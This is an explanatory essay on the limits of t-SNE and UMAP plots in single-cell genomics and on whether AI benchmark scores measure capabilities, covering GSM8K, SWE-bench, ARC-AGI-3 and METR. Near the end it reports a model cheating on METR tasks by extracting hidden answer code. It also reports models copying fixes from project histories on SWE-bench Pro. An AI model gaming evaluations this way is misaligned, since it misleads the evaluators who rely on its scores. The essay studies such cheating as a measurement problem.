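"Almost all" gives every possible list equal weight, and in a typical list each point is a neighbour of about half the others, whereas a biologist's list might give each cell 15 or 30 neighbours. If every point has the same small number of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed in flat space grows only with the logarithm of n. The general formula gives just 1.9 dimensions for 10,000 points when α is 1, which doesn't rule out a two-dimensional plot. The theorems best support the claim that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for typical data as the number of points grows. They don't show how much is wrong with any particular plot, and real data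 may be easier to draw than random lists.

Snoeck and colleagues studied random lists in which points in the same cluster were more likely to be neighbours. The number of dimensions needed usually still grew with n, unless nearly all points in a cluster were neighbours of one another. This is consistent with the earlier proofs that t-SNE can show well-separated clusters, since a plot can place every cell in the right cluster and still get most of each cell's neighbours wrong.

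Distances are also hard to preserve in two dimensions. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) write that preserving all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20 percent would require at least 1,842 dimensions. However, that figure comes from a standard formula, 8 ln(10,000)/0.2², which gives a number of dimensions sufficient for any dataset of that size. The hardest datasets need a number of the same order, but others may need far fewer. Two dimensions are too few even for four equidistant points, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart. In data from mouse embryos, Chari and Pachter found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight roughly equidistant cells.

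### The elephant in the cell data

Chari and Pachter argue more broadly that t-SNE and UMAP plots do more harm than good when biologists use them to explore data. They compared plots of several datasets with the original gene measurements. Each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot overlapped little with its 30 nearest in the data. The average Jaccard distance, which is the share of cells in either list that are not in both, was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 cells. The plots were also poor at showing which cell types were most alike. Rankings of the types by distance in the plot had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the rankings in the data.

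Biologists often have to merge data from two laboratories or machines, and they check the result by seeing whether the two sets of dots mix in a plot. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two programs. Both programs mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but in the UMAP plots, one appeared to have mixed them thoroughly and the other hardly at all. A biologist who relied on the plots could have chosen one program over the other without good reason.

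The plot also depends on the method's settings. In plots of mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb, some populations of cells appeared in only one of the two conditions when UMAP used 5 neighbours per cell, but not when it used 50. A reader who saw only one of these plots couldn't tell whether a missing population was due to biology or to the setting.

The paper is best known for a plot of cells in the shape of an elephant. Chari and Pachter made it with Picasso, a neural network they trained to fit cells inside any outline while keeping some of the distances between them. They compared the elephant with t-SNE and UMAP plots on how well each matched the distances between cell types in the data and how well it kept the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well or better. They concluded that the shapes in the usual plots are arbitrary.

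Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the comparison on the same three datasets and got the same results. Their objection is that both measures are about distance, which t-SNE and UMAP were never meant to keep. Biologists often want to see which cells belong together, so Lause and colleagues added measures of that. They checked how often a dot's ten nearest dots belonged to the same cell type, and how many of them were also among the cell's ten nearest in the data:

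| What the reader wants to know | t-SNE and UMAP | Two-dimensional PCA | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the cell types? | No better than the elephant | Best | As good as t-SNE and UMAP, or better |
| Do nearby dots belong to the same type? | Over 90 percent do | Under 62 percent do | Under 62 percent do |
| Are nearby dots the cell's nearest neighbours? | Between 15 and 40 percent are | Under 5 percent are | Under 5 percent are |

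The elephant is therefore a fair test of whether distances between islands are meaningful, and t-SNE and UMAP fail it. But it does not support the claim that their plots are arbitrary in general, because the elephant mixes cell types that t-SNE and UMAP keep apart. Lause and colleagues don't address Chari and Pachter's other evidence, such as the merged pancreas cells.

The two teams' measurements of individual neighbours are more similar than their conclusions. If 40 percent of a dot's neighbours are correct, the Jaccard distance is 0.75, so both teams found that most of the dots around a given dot are not its nearest cells. Lause and colleagues add that the wrong neighbours usually come from close by and belong to the same type. That may be good enough for a biologist identifying cell types, but it is not for one who wants to find the single cell most like a given cell.

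Biologists usually define cell types by running a clustering program on the same data that they plot. Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the same list of neighbours to both the clustering program and the plotting program, so agreement between the plot and the clusters doesn't independently confirm either. Lause and colleagues recognised a version of this problem and simulated cells whose true types they knew. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, while PCA and the elephant did not. This is better evidence than the original labels, although simulated cells may have clearer differences between types than real ones.

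They also found that the types had much higher silhouette scores in t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the full gene data. They took this as a sign that distances in high dimensions are unreliable and perhaps not worth keeping. It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether they are right, because t-SNE can produce distinct islands by removing noise or by exaggerating small differences, as the impostor datasets show. The simulation shows that t-SNE can separate types that exist, but someone who sees two islands in new data doesn't yet know whether there are two types.

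Both teams advise against using positions in the plot for further calculations, but they disagree about exploration. Chari and Pachter recommend showing specific features with targeted charts, such as a heatmap of the genes that distinguish each cluster. Lause and colleagues would use t-SNE and UMAP to come up with hypotheses and then test these in the full data. That advice is reasonable for a biologist who does run the test, because a plot can be a useful source of hypotheses even if they are often wrong, as long as nobody treats them as findings.

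### How often researchers use the plots for the wrong question

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. The researchers sorted the uses into seven tasks and drew on earlier experiments to decide which ones suited the two methods. They judged both suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for estimating the distance between points or clusters, how well classes separate, or how dense a cluster is.

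Papers on the suitable tasks mostly used suitable methods. Papers on the other four tasks used suitable methods much less often, because many used t-SNE or UMAP for those tasks too. About 44 percent of all papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Others justified t-SNE or UMAP by saying it represents the data faithfully, even when they used it to study distances.

These counts measure mismatches between method and task, which create a risk of error. Jeon and colleagues didn't check how many of the papers reached a false conclusion, and some may have confirmed what they saw in the plot by other means. The two people who classified the papers agreed only moderately at first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and settled their differences by discussion. Switching to PCA or multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce distances directly, doesn't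 solve the problem, since around half the papers that used them also applied them to an unsuitable task.

Scientists in other fields make similar mistakes. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, counted citations in 21,249 publications outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, and then read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that misinterpretation was common, particularly when authors described what they saw in a plot. The habits of the fields differ. UMAP is among the three most cited methods only in biology and medicine, while PCA is popular in physics, chemistry and business. (Citations are an imperfect guide to use, since many people run PCA without citing anyone for it.)

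Cashman and colleagues also describe a practice that makes it easy to mistake the plot's shape for the data's. Researchers first check that a plot shows something they already know, such as two familiar cell types in separate clusters. If it does, they trust the plot and use it to form new ideas about the data. The check is worth doing, but it only supports using the plot for similar questions. Seeing two known types in separate clusters is some evidence that the plot can separate types, but no evidence that the distance between the clusters is accurate.

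Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods, six in visual analytics and six in other fields, to learn why people misuse them. Five had trouble choosing a final plot because the result changed so much with the settings, and three of those five didn't know how to choose the settings. Four could name no methods beyond t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Three said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might object to anything less familiar. Twelve interviews are too few to estimate how common each reason is. A researcher can also choose UMAP to please reviewers without believing that the distances in the plot match those in the data, but readers of the published plot may still believe it.

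Widely read guides to t-SNE and UMAP warned about this misuse in 2016 and 2019, but papers published afterwards show the same pattern. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists in these methods and concluded that more academic papers would do little good, because people with no reason to doubt their plots rarely read such papers. An earlier version of the study, by Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), suggested letting software choose the method and settings for each task. The later version is more cautious, because full automation could discourage people from learning what the plots leave out. The software would also need to be told which question the user is asking, and users often don't settle on one until they have seen the plot.

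### The All of Us ancestry plot

In February 2024, All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, published an analysis of about 245,000 human genomes in *Nature*. It included a UMAP plot that showed participants as dots coloured by self-reported race and ethnicity, and many of the colours formed separate clusters. The plot set off a public argument, in which several geneticists objected that it made racial groups look like distinct biological categories, which they are not.

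The objection is well founded if a reader takes the gaps as a measure of genetic difference. Most human genetic variation is between members of the same population, and two people from different continents differ, on average, only slightly more than two people from the same one. Ancestry also varies by degrees, and many Americans have ancestors from several continents. UMAP concentrates on each person's nearest neighbours, so it can turn these gradual differences into clusters with empty space between them. The size of a cluster is also misleading because it depends heavily on how many participants are in the group, so a large group can cover more of the plot than a small one that is genetically more varied.

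The plot did show that the programme had recruited people with many kinds of ancestry, which was one of its aims, and that people who report the same race often have similar genomes. Both points hold whether or not the gaps in the plot are meaningful. But a plot in a prominent journal reaches many people who have never heard of UMAP and will read it like a map. The same paper charted the estimated proportions of each participant's ancestry, which makes people of mixed ancestry easy to see.

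## What it takes for a benchmark to measure a capability

Reasoning is a construct that no one can observe directly. AI evaluators infer it from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If they doubt that a model can reason, they have no direct measurements of reasoning to check, whereas a biologist who doubts a UMAP plot can check the full gene measurements. The construct validity of a score is the degree to which it supports claims about the construct.

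### From school arithmetic to reasoning

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, with 1,319 reserved for testing. A problem might say that Mia buys three packs of 12 pencils and gives away 10, then ask how many she has left. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to show how a benchmark connects a capability to a claim. The capability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer the problems in a few words. The scoring rule is exact match, so a model gets a point for 26 and nothing for any other answer. The claim is that the scores reveal something about what GSM8K's creators called "the informal reasoning ability of large language models".

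A task can be a poor measure of a capability because it also requires other skills. GSM8K's creators attributed the problems' difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a model can also plan the right steps but multiply incorrectly. The creators gave their own model a calculator to prevent such errors. Bean and colleagues suggest building the fix into the benchmark so that all models' scores are comparable. For instance, a model could answer with the expression 3 × 12 − 10, and the scoring program would calculate the result. A task can also leave out much of the capability. People reason when they plan a journey or weigh up a legal case, and GSM8K includes neither.

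Even a well-chosen task can have unrepresentative questions. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Questions can also leak into a model's training data, which is known as contamination. A correct answer then earns the same score whether the model worked it out or had seen it before. When researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, several families of models did noticeably worse on them than on the originals, probably because of contamination, though the leading models of the time lost little.

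Exact-match scoring ignores everything except the final answer. If the correct answer is 26, a model that reaches it through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same point as one that reasons correctly, and a strict scoring program may give nothing to a model that writes "twenty-six".

Finally, a claim about a model can go further than its benchmark score supports. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, since human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability. The further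 a claim goes beyond what the benchmark measured, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against rejecting a benchmark because it doesn't measure reasoning, when it could still support a narrower claim.

### The definition that developers skip

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework from political science that divides measurement into four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that connects the word to things we can observe. The *measurement instruments* are the questions, instructions and scoring rules, and the *measurements* are the resulting scores.

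Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what is demeaning. To systematize it, researchers might choose certain groups, such as women and people over 40, and list patterns of language that demean them, like comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They would also say how the patterns combine, for instance by adding up how often each one occurs. They would wait until then to decide who should read the texts and to write instructions for the readers. At this point a colleague might notice that the list leaves out common slurs, and the researchers could add them before anyone had labelled any texts.

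AI developers tend to skip the second level and go straight from a word to a set of questions. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), an earlier version of the same argument, describes two benchmarks that relied on crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks. Without an explicit definition, the workers had to rely on their own understandings of the concept, which could contradict each other. Writing a definition also lets more people take part, because someone who can't read the scoring code may still have a view on what counts as demeaning.

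GSM8K does better than many benchmarks because its creators named both a capability and a task. But "informal reasoning" has no definition apart from the problems. One possible definition is that a model reasons informally if it picks the right operations, ignores irrelevant facts, and gives the same answer when only the names in a problem change. Evaluators could test each part separately. Testing the last part would be useful because researchers have found that changing the names in arithmetic problems can change scores drastically.

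### Three accounts of construct validity

Once a construct is defined, researchers still need to decide what evidence would show that a score measures it. Psychologists have given three main answers, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares them as standards for language models.

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, the expected relationships it has with other constructs and with things people can observe. Reasoning, for example, should correlate with working memory but only weakly with emotional intelligence. A test of reasoning is valid to the extent that its scores follow this pattern.

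Under this account, the developers of a reasoning benchmark must write down the expected correlations before they write any questions. They would then build a separate benchmark for each narrow task that belongs to reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and combine the results into a weighted average, of which GSM8K would be at most one component. Finally, they would run many models on these and other benchmarks to check whether the expected correlations appear. If they don't, either the benchmark or the network could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible at the start, but researchers who always blamed the benchmark would never discover an error in the network.

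Freiesleben favours this account and suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, while allowing that the classification for language models may turn out to be different. Some evidence already suggests that it will. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to group the benchmark results of 591 language models according to this theory and could not get an acceptable fit. However, the benchmarks were not designed to measure the abilities the theory describes, so results from benchmarks that were might fit.

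Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane defined validity as how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Suppose a school wants to use GSM8K scores to choose a chatbot to tutor ten-year-olds. On this account, the school has to argue that the chatbot solved the problems without having seen them, that it can also solve the problems in the school's textbook, that it can explain its solutions to a child, and that pupils will learn from the explanations. GSM8K provides some evidence for the second claim and none for the last two. The same score might be enough for a company that wants a program to check its worksheets. This is close to Parker's view that models should be adequate for a purpose.

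Freiesleben objects that this approach explains little about what reasoning is, and notes that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. But the school can leave reasoning out of its argument. The objection matters more for a developer who, with no particular use in mind, announces that a new model reasons better.

Denny Borsboom and two colleagues set a stricter standard in 2004. Under it, a test measures a quality only if the quality exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, as heat causes the mercury in a thermometer to rise. In Borsboom's words, "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". To meet this standard, researchers would have to find whatever does the reasoning inside a language model and show that changes to it change the GSM8K score. So far they have mostly found mechanisms for much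 narrower things, such as addition or facts about a particular city.

Freiesleben finds it too restrictive to conclude that nobody has yet measured reasoning in a language model, because people use words like "reasoning" to describe and predict what models do, and the words can do this whether or not a matching part exists inside. However, Borsboom's account explains a problem that the network account can miss. If every developer trained its models on the GSM8K answers, the models that memorized best might score highest. These might also be the largest models, which do well on other benchmarks too, so the expected correlations could survive even though the GSM8K scores no longer came from reasoning.

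### Separating capability from format

Two tests can also correlate because they have the same format. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Researchers measure each of several qualities with each of several methods and put the correlations between all the tests in one table. The invented correlations below are for two capabilities and two formats across a group of language models:

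| Invented figures | Arithmetic, multiple choice | History, multiple choice | Arithmetic, free answer | History, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | 0.90 | | | |
| History, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.90 | | |
| Arithmetic, free answer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | |
| History, free answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Each test correlates at 0.90 with a repeat of itself. Tests of the same capability in different formats correlate at 0.50; a high correlation here is called *convergent validity*. Tests of different capabilities should correlate less, which is called *discriminant validity*. They do when the formats also differ (0.30), but not when the format is the same (0.70). An evaluator who used only multiple-choice tests would see the 0.70 and might conclude that arithmetic and history are almost the same capability.

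The table also shows how much each influence matters. Suppose that every score is the sum of a capability effect, a format effect and noise, and that format effects are unrelated to each other and to the capabilities. Two tests of the same capability in different formats then share only the capability, so their correlation of 0.50 means that capability accounts for 50 percent of the variance. Sharing a format raises the correlation between different capabilities from 0.30 to 0.70, so format accounts for 40 percent and noise for the remaining 10 percent.

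Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this method to 56 real benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. Few benchmarks come in matched pairs like those in the table, so the researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept that developers said each one measured. They then ran 53 models on all 56 and compared how the models ranked on each. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. Benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as the scoring format, sometimes agreed more than those that shared a concept.

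These results show that rankings alone aren't enough to tell whether a model that leads on a reasoning benchmark is especially good at reasoning. They don't show that the benchmarks are bad. Two safety benchmarks can disagree because their developers had different but reasonable ideas of safety, which an explicit definition would have revealed. And if larger models are better at nearly everything, even perfect tests of knowledge and reasoning would rank models in much the same order.

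There is more specific evidence against BBQ, which tests for social bias with short scenes about people from different groups. Many scenes omit who did something, so the right answer is that one can't tell. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. An earlier analysis of 29 models had also grouped BBQ with reasoning. This is plausible because a model has to read carefully to notice that information is missing. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a customer could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

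### What developers report about their benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often developers provide the evidence these accounts call for. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected and reviewed 445 articles that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

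A second expert reviewed a random 46 of the articles. Agreement across 30 questions averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa. For a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to two reviewers agreeing about 76 percent of the time. With that much disagreement, small differences between the review's percentages mean little, but the larger gaps in reporting are hard to explain by reviewers' judgement alone.

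About 78.2 percent of the articles defined what they set out to measure. Of these definitions, 47.8 percent were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41 percent of all the articles gave a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the articles (53.4 percent) presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35.2 percent compared it with other benchmarks of similar things. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

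Only 16.0 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers may mistake a chance difference between models for a real one. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, a score of 95 percent has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/1,319), or 0.6 percentage points. A one-point gap between models scoring 95 and 96 percent could therefore easily be due to chance, although comparing their answers question by question can detect smaller differences.

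The review measures what authors wrote about their benchmarks, which is only indirect evidence of whether the benchmarks work. A benchmark can be valid even if its developers never argued that it was, and an article can count as presenting evidence even if the evidence is thin. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of the six conferences, and these include some of the most influential benchmarks.

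### Extracting capabilities from many scores

If no single benchmark can be trusted, a researcher might look for the capabilities that many benchmarks have in common. Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote the review, tried this in a 2025 Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The thesis used the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Models' scores on pairs of subtasks had an average correlation of 0.64.

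Kearns compared a new method with two existing ones. Psychologists would use a latent factor model, an extension of Spearman's model of intelligence to several factors:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a language model's 19 scores, f is its level on a few underlying capabilities, L is how much each subtask depends on each capability, and e is what is peculiar to each subtask. The equation leaves out the language model's size, although larger models usually score higher. Computer scientists have built "observational scaling laws" by extracting capabilities with PCA and using them to predict other scores. PCA has no error term, so a subtask's peculiarities, such as an awkward answer format, can end up in the extracted capabilities.

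Kearns's *structured capabilities model* keeps the error term and also lets each capability depend on size:

f = w log n + ε

where n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), w is how strongly each capability grows with size, and ε is the rest. Kearns also converted the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near 100 percent. Up to constants, a score b becomes log((b − c)/(1 − b)), where c is the score a model would get by guessing. If c is 25 percent, a score of 62.5 percent, halfway between guessing and perfection, becomes 0.

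The ordinary factor model produced one factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variance shared by the subtasks. This factor was moderately related to size, so Kearns took it as a proxy for size. The structured model produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. The largest is strongest in tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, the next in tasks that involve common sense or sarcasm, and the smallest in tasks that require keeping track of several steps.

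Kearns attributes this clearer picture to including size. However, a model with converted scores and no information about size produced almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the clearer picture probably comes from converting the scores. Including size did improve two measures that reward a good fit and penalise extra complexity, but the model then reproduced the correlations between scores slightly less well.

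Kearns tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using them to predict the top fifth of scores on the hidden subtask. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the observational scaling law and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than the scaling law on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of the average advantage came from one subtask. The estimated capabilities seem to predict scores better than size does, but there is little evidence that Kearns's way of estimating them is better than PCA.

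As with Spearman's g, a factor found this way needn't have a single cause, and Kearns makes no causal claim. Researchers name the factors afterwards, by deciding what the tasks have in common. Since every subtask was scored as multiple choice, the analysis can't separate skill at multiple choice from other abilities, a problem Campbell and Fiske designed their table to expose. Many openly available models are adapted from the same few originals, so they may share strengths that have little to do with how capabilities are organised. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to reduce such duplication, while Kearns removed only models with incomplete results.

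A better test would use the network that Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Researchers would predict which subtasks belong to which capability before seeing the data, then check the prediction on new benchmarks in other formats. Kearns suggests a similar next step.

### Whether a benchmark needs a construct at all

In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. By that definition, if GSM8K scores predict how well models fill in tax forms, then GSM8K is a valid test for choosing a model for that task, whether or not it measures reasoning.

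For a single, well-defined decision, evidence that test scores relate to the outcome of interest is often enough, even without a theory of the capability being tested. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used general tests to select staff without showing that the tests were related to the job. The Court could decide the case using evidence about how test scores related to work, without a theory of intelligence.

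But language model benchmarks correlate with almost everything. All the correlations in Kearns's data were statistically significant, so by Guilford's rule each of the 19 subtasks would be a valid test of every other, and a developer could call any of them a test of reasoning or of sarcasm.

A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose GSM8K scores correlate at 0.64 with performance on tax forms across models of all sizes, and a company is choosing from a shortlist whose GSM8K scores vary only a third as much. If the relationship is linear and predictions are equally uncertain at every level, the correlation within the shortlist is

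(0.64/3) / √(1 − 0.64² + (0.64/3)²)

or about 0.27. A test that separates weak models from strong ones may be little help in choosing between strong ones.

Goodhart's law also applies to correlations. If students who want to study medicine drop humanities for science to raise their entrance exam scores, the exam may become worse at identifying those who will do well at medical school. No one can foresee this from a past correlation alone, but someone who knows what the exam measures can see which changes would raise scores without making better doctors. Similarly, a developer can raise a model's GSM8K score by training it on thousands of similar problems. An evaluator with a clear definition of reasoning has grounds to doubt that this training will also make the model better at tax forms. An evaluator without one is in the same position as Guilford, and would do better to report the correlation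 between GSM8K scores and performance on tax forms, along with the models used to calculate it.

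## Benchmark scores compared with performance in use

The most direct way to find out where a benchmark score predicts performance in use is to measure both. Researchers have done this for language models that write software, give medical advice and guide beginners in a laboratory. They first need to know how reliable the score is, because benchmarks contain errors and the same model can get very different scores under different conditions.

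### Errors in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. The model gets the code of one of 12 open-source projects and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to solve it. The changed code must then pass a set of automated tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. The project's developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works can still fail.

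In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a function called "get_annotation". In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for something the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three because the developers had fixed all three at once.

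The audit covered tasks that were hard for a model, so 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so a better model could gain only 2.7 points without solving any of the 82.

Contamination, in which a model has seen the tasks or their solutions during training, instead raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details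 of the problem description. Contamination also helps models pass flawed tests, since a test that requires an unstated name is easiest for a model that has memorized the original code.

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. This conclusion is convincing for the last few points below the ceiling, but less so for the difference between a score of 30 percent and one of 75 percent, which is hard to explain by memorization and faulty tests alone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

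OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks, while panels of five engineers put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent. Any flawed tasks that the filter missed would raise both counts.

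If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6 percent. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark. A model can pass a broken task because some tests are too weak to reject an incomplete fix, which the engineers saw as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason. A score of 80 percent can therefore be any mixture of sound, incomplete and copied fixes.

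### The software around the model

Even on a benchmark without errors, a model's score can depend on the software used to run it. A model can't play a game or edit a file by itself, so evaluators connect it to a program called a harness, which passes it information, carries out its choices, and determines how much it can remember.

How the model was set up for testing mattered a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and they are scored on how many actions they take compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the organisation that runs the benchmark, reports scores for OpenAI's flagship model in two setups. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's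 private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with those features.

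Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra's score on that harness was about eight times Sol's, but the reports made it look about thirteen times as high.

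OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With settings that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent for the average human tester. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. Much of the apparent inability to learn was a lack of memory. Users of OpenAI's own products would not have encountered this problem, because those products keep both settings on.

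Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC Prize's games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. For this reason, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Three ways to count cheating

The research organisation METR measures an AI model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length is counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

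METR's usual practice is to count cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The estimates differ so much because of how a horizon is calculated. METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, p(t) is the chance of success, h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls. On this curve, the odds of success shrink by the same factor each time the task doubles in length.

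Suppose a model solves 80 percent of two-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with four honest solutions, two failures and four cases of cheating. If we leave out the cheating, it solved four of six, odds of 2 to 1. The odds have halved over three doublings, from 2 hours to 16, so they will halve again over the next three and reach 1 to 1 at 128 hours. The other two ways of counting give very different answers:

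| Treatment of cheating | Invented model, 16-hour tasks solved | Invented model, horizon | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 4 of 10 | 10 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 4 of 6 | 128 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 8 of 10 | No limit | Over 270 hours |

The ways of handling cheating measure different things. If cheating counts as failure, the result estimates how often the model solves tasks in this test without cheating. If it counts as success, the result estimates how often the model gets past the scoring program. Excluding attempts that involve cheating is meant to estimate what the model could do if it didn't cheat, but this assumes that it cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to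 the estimate.

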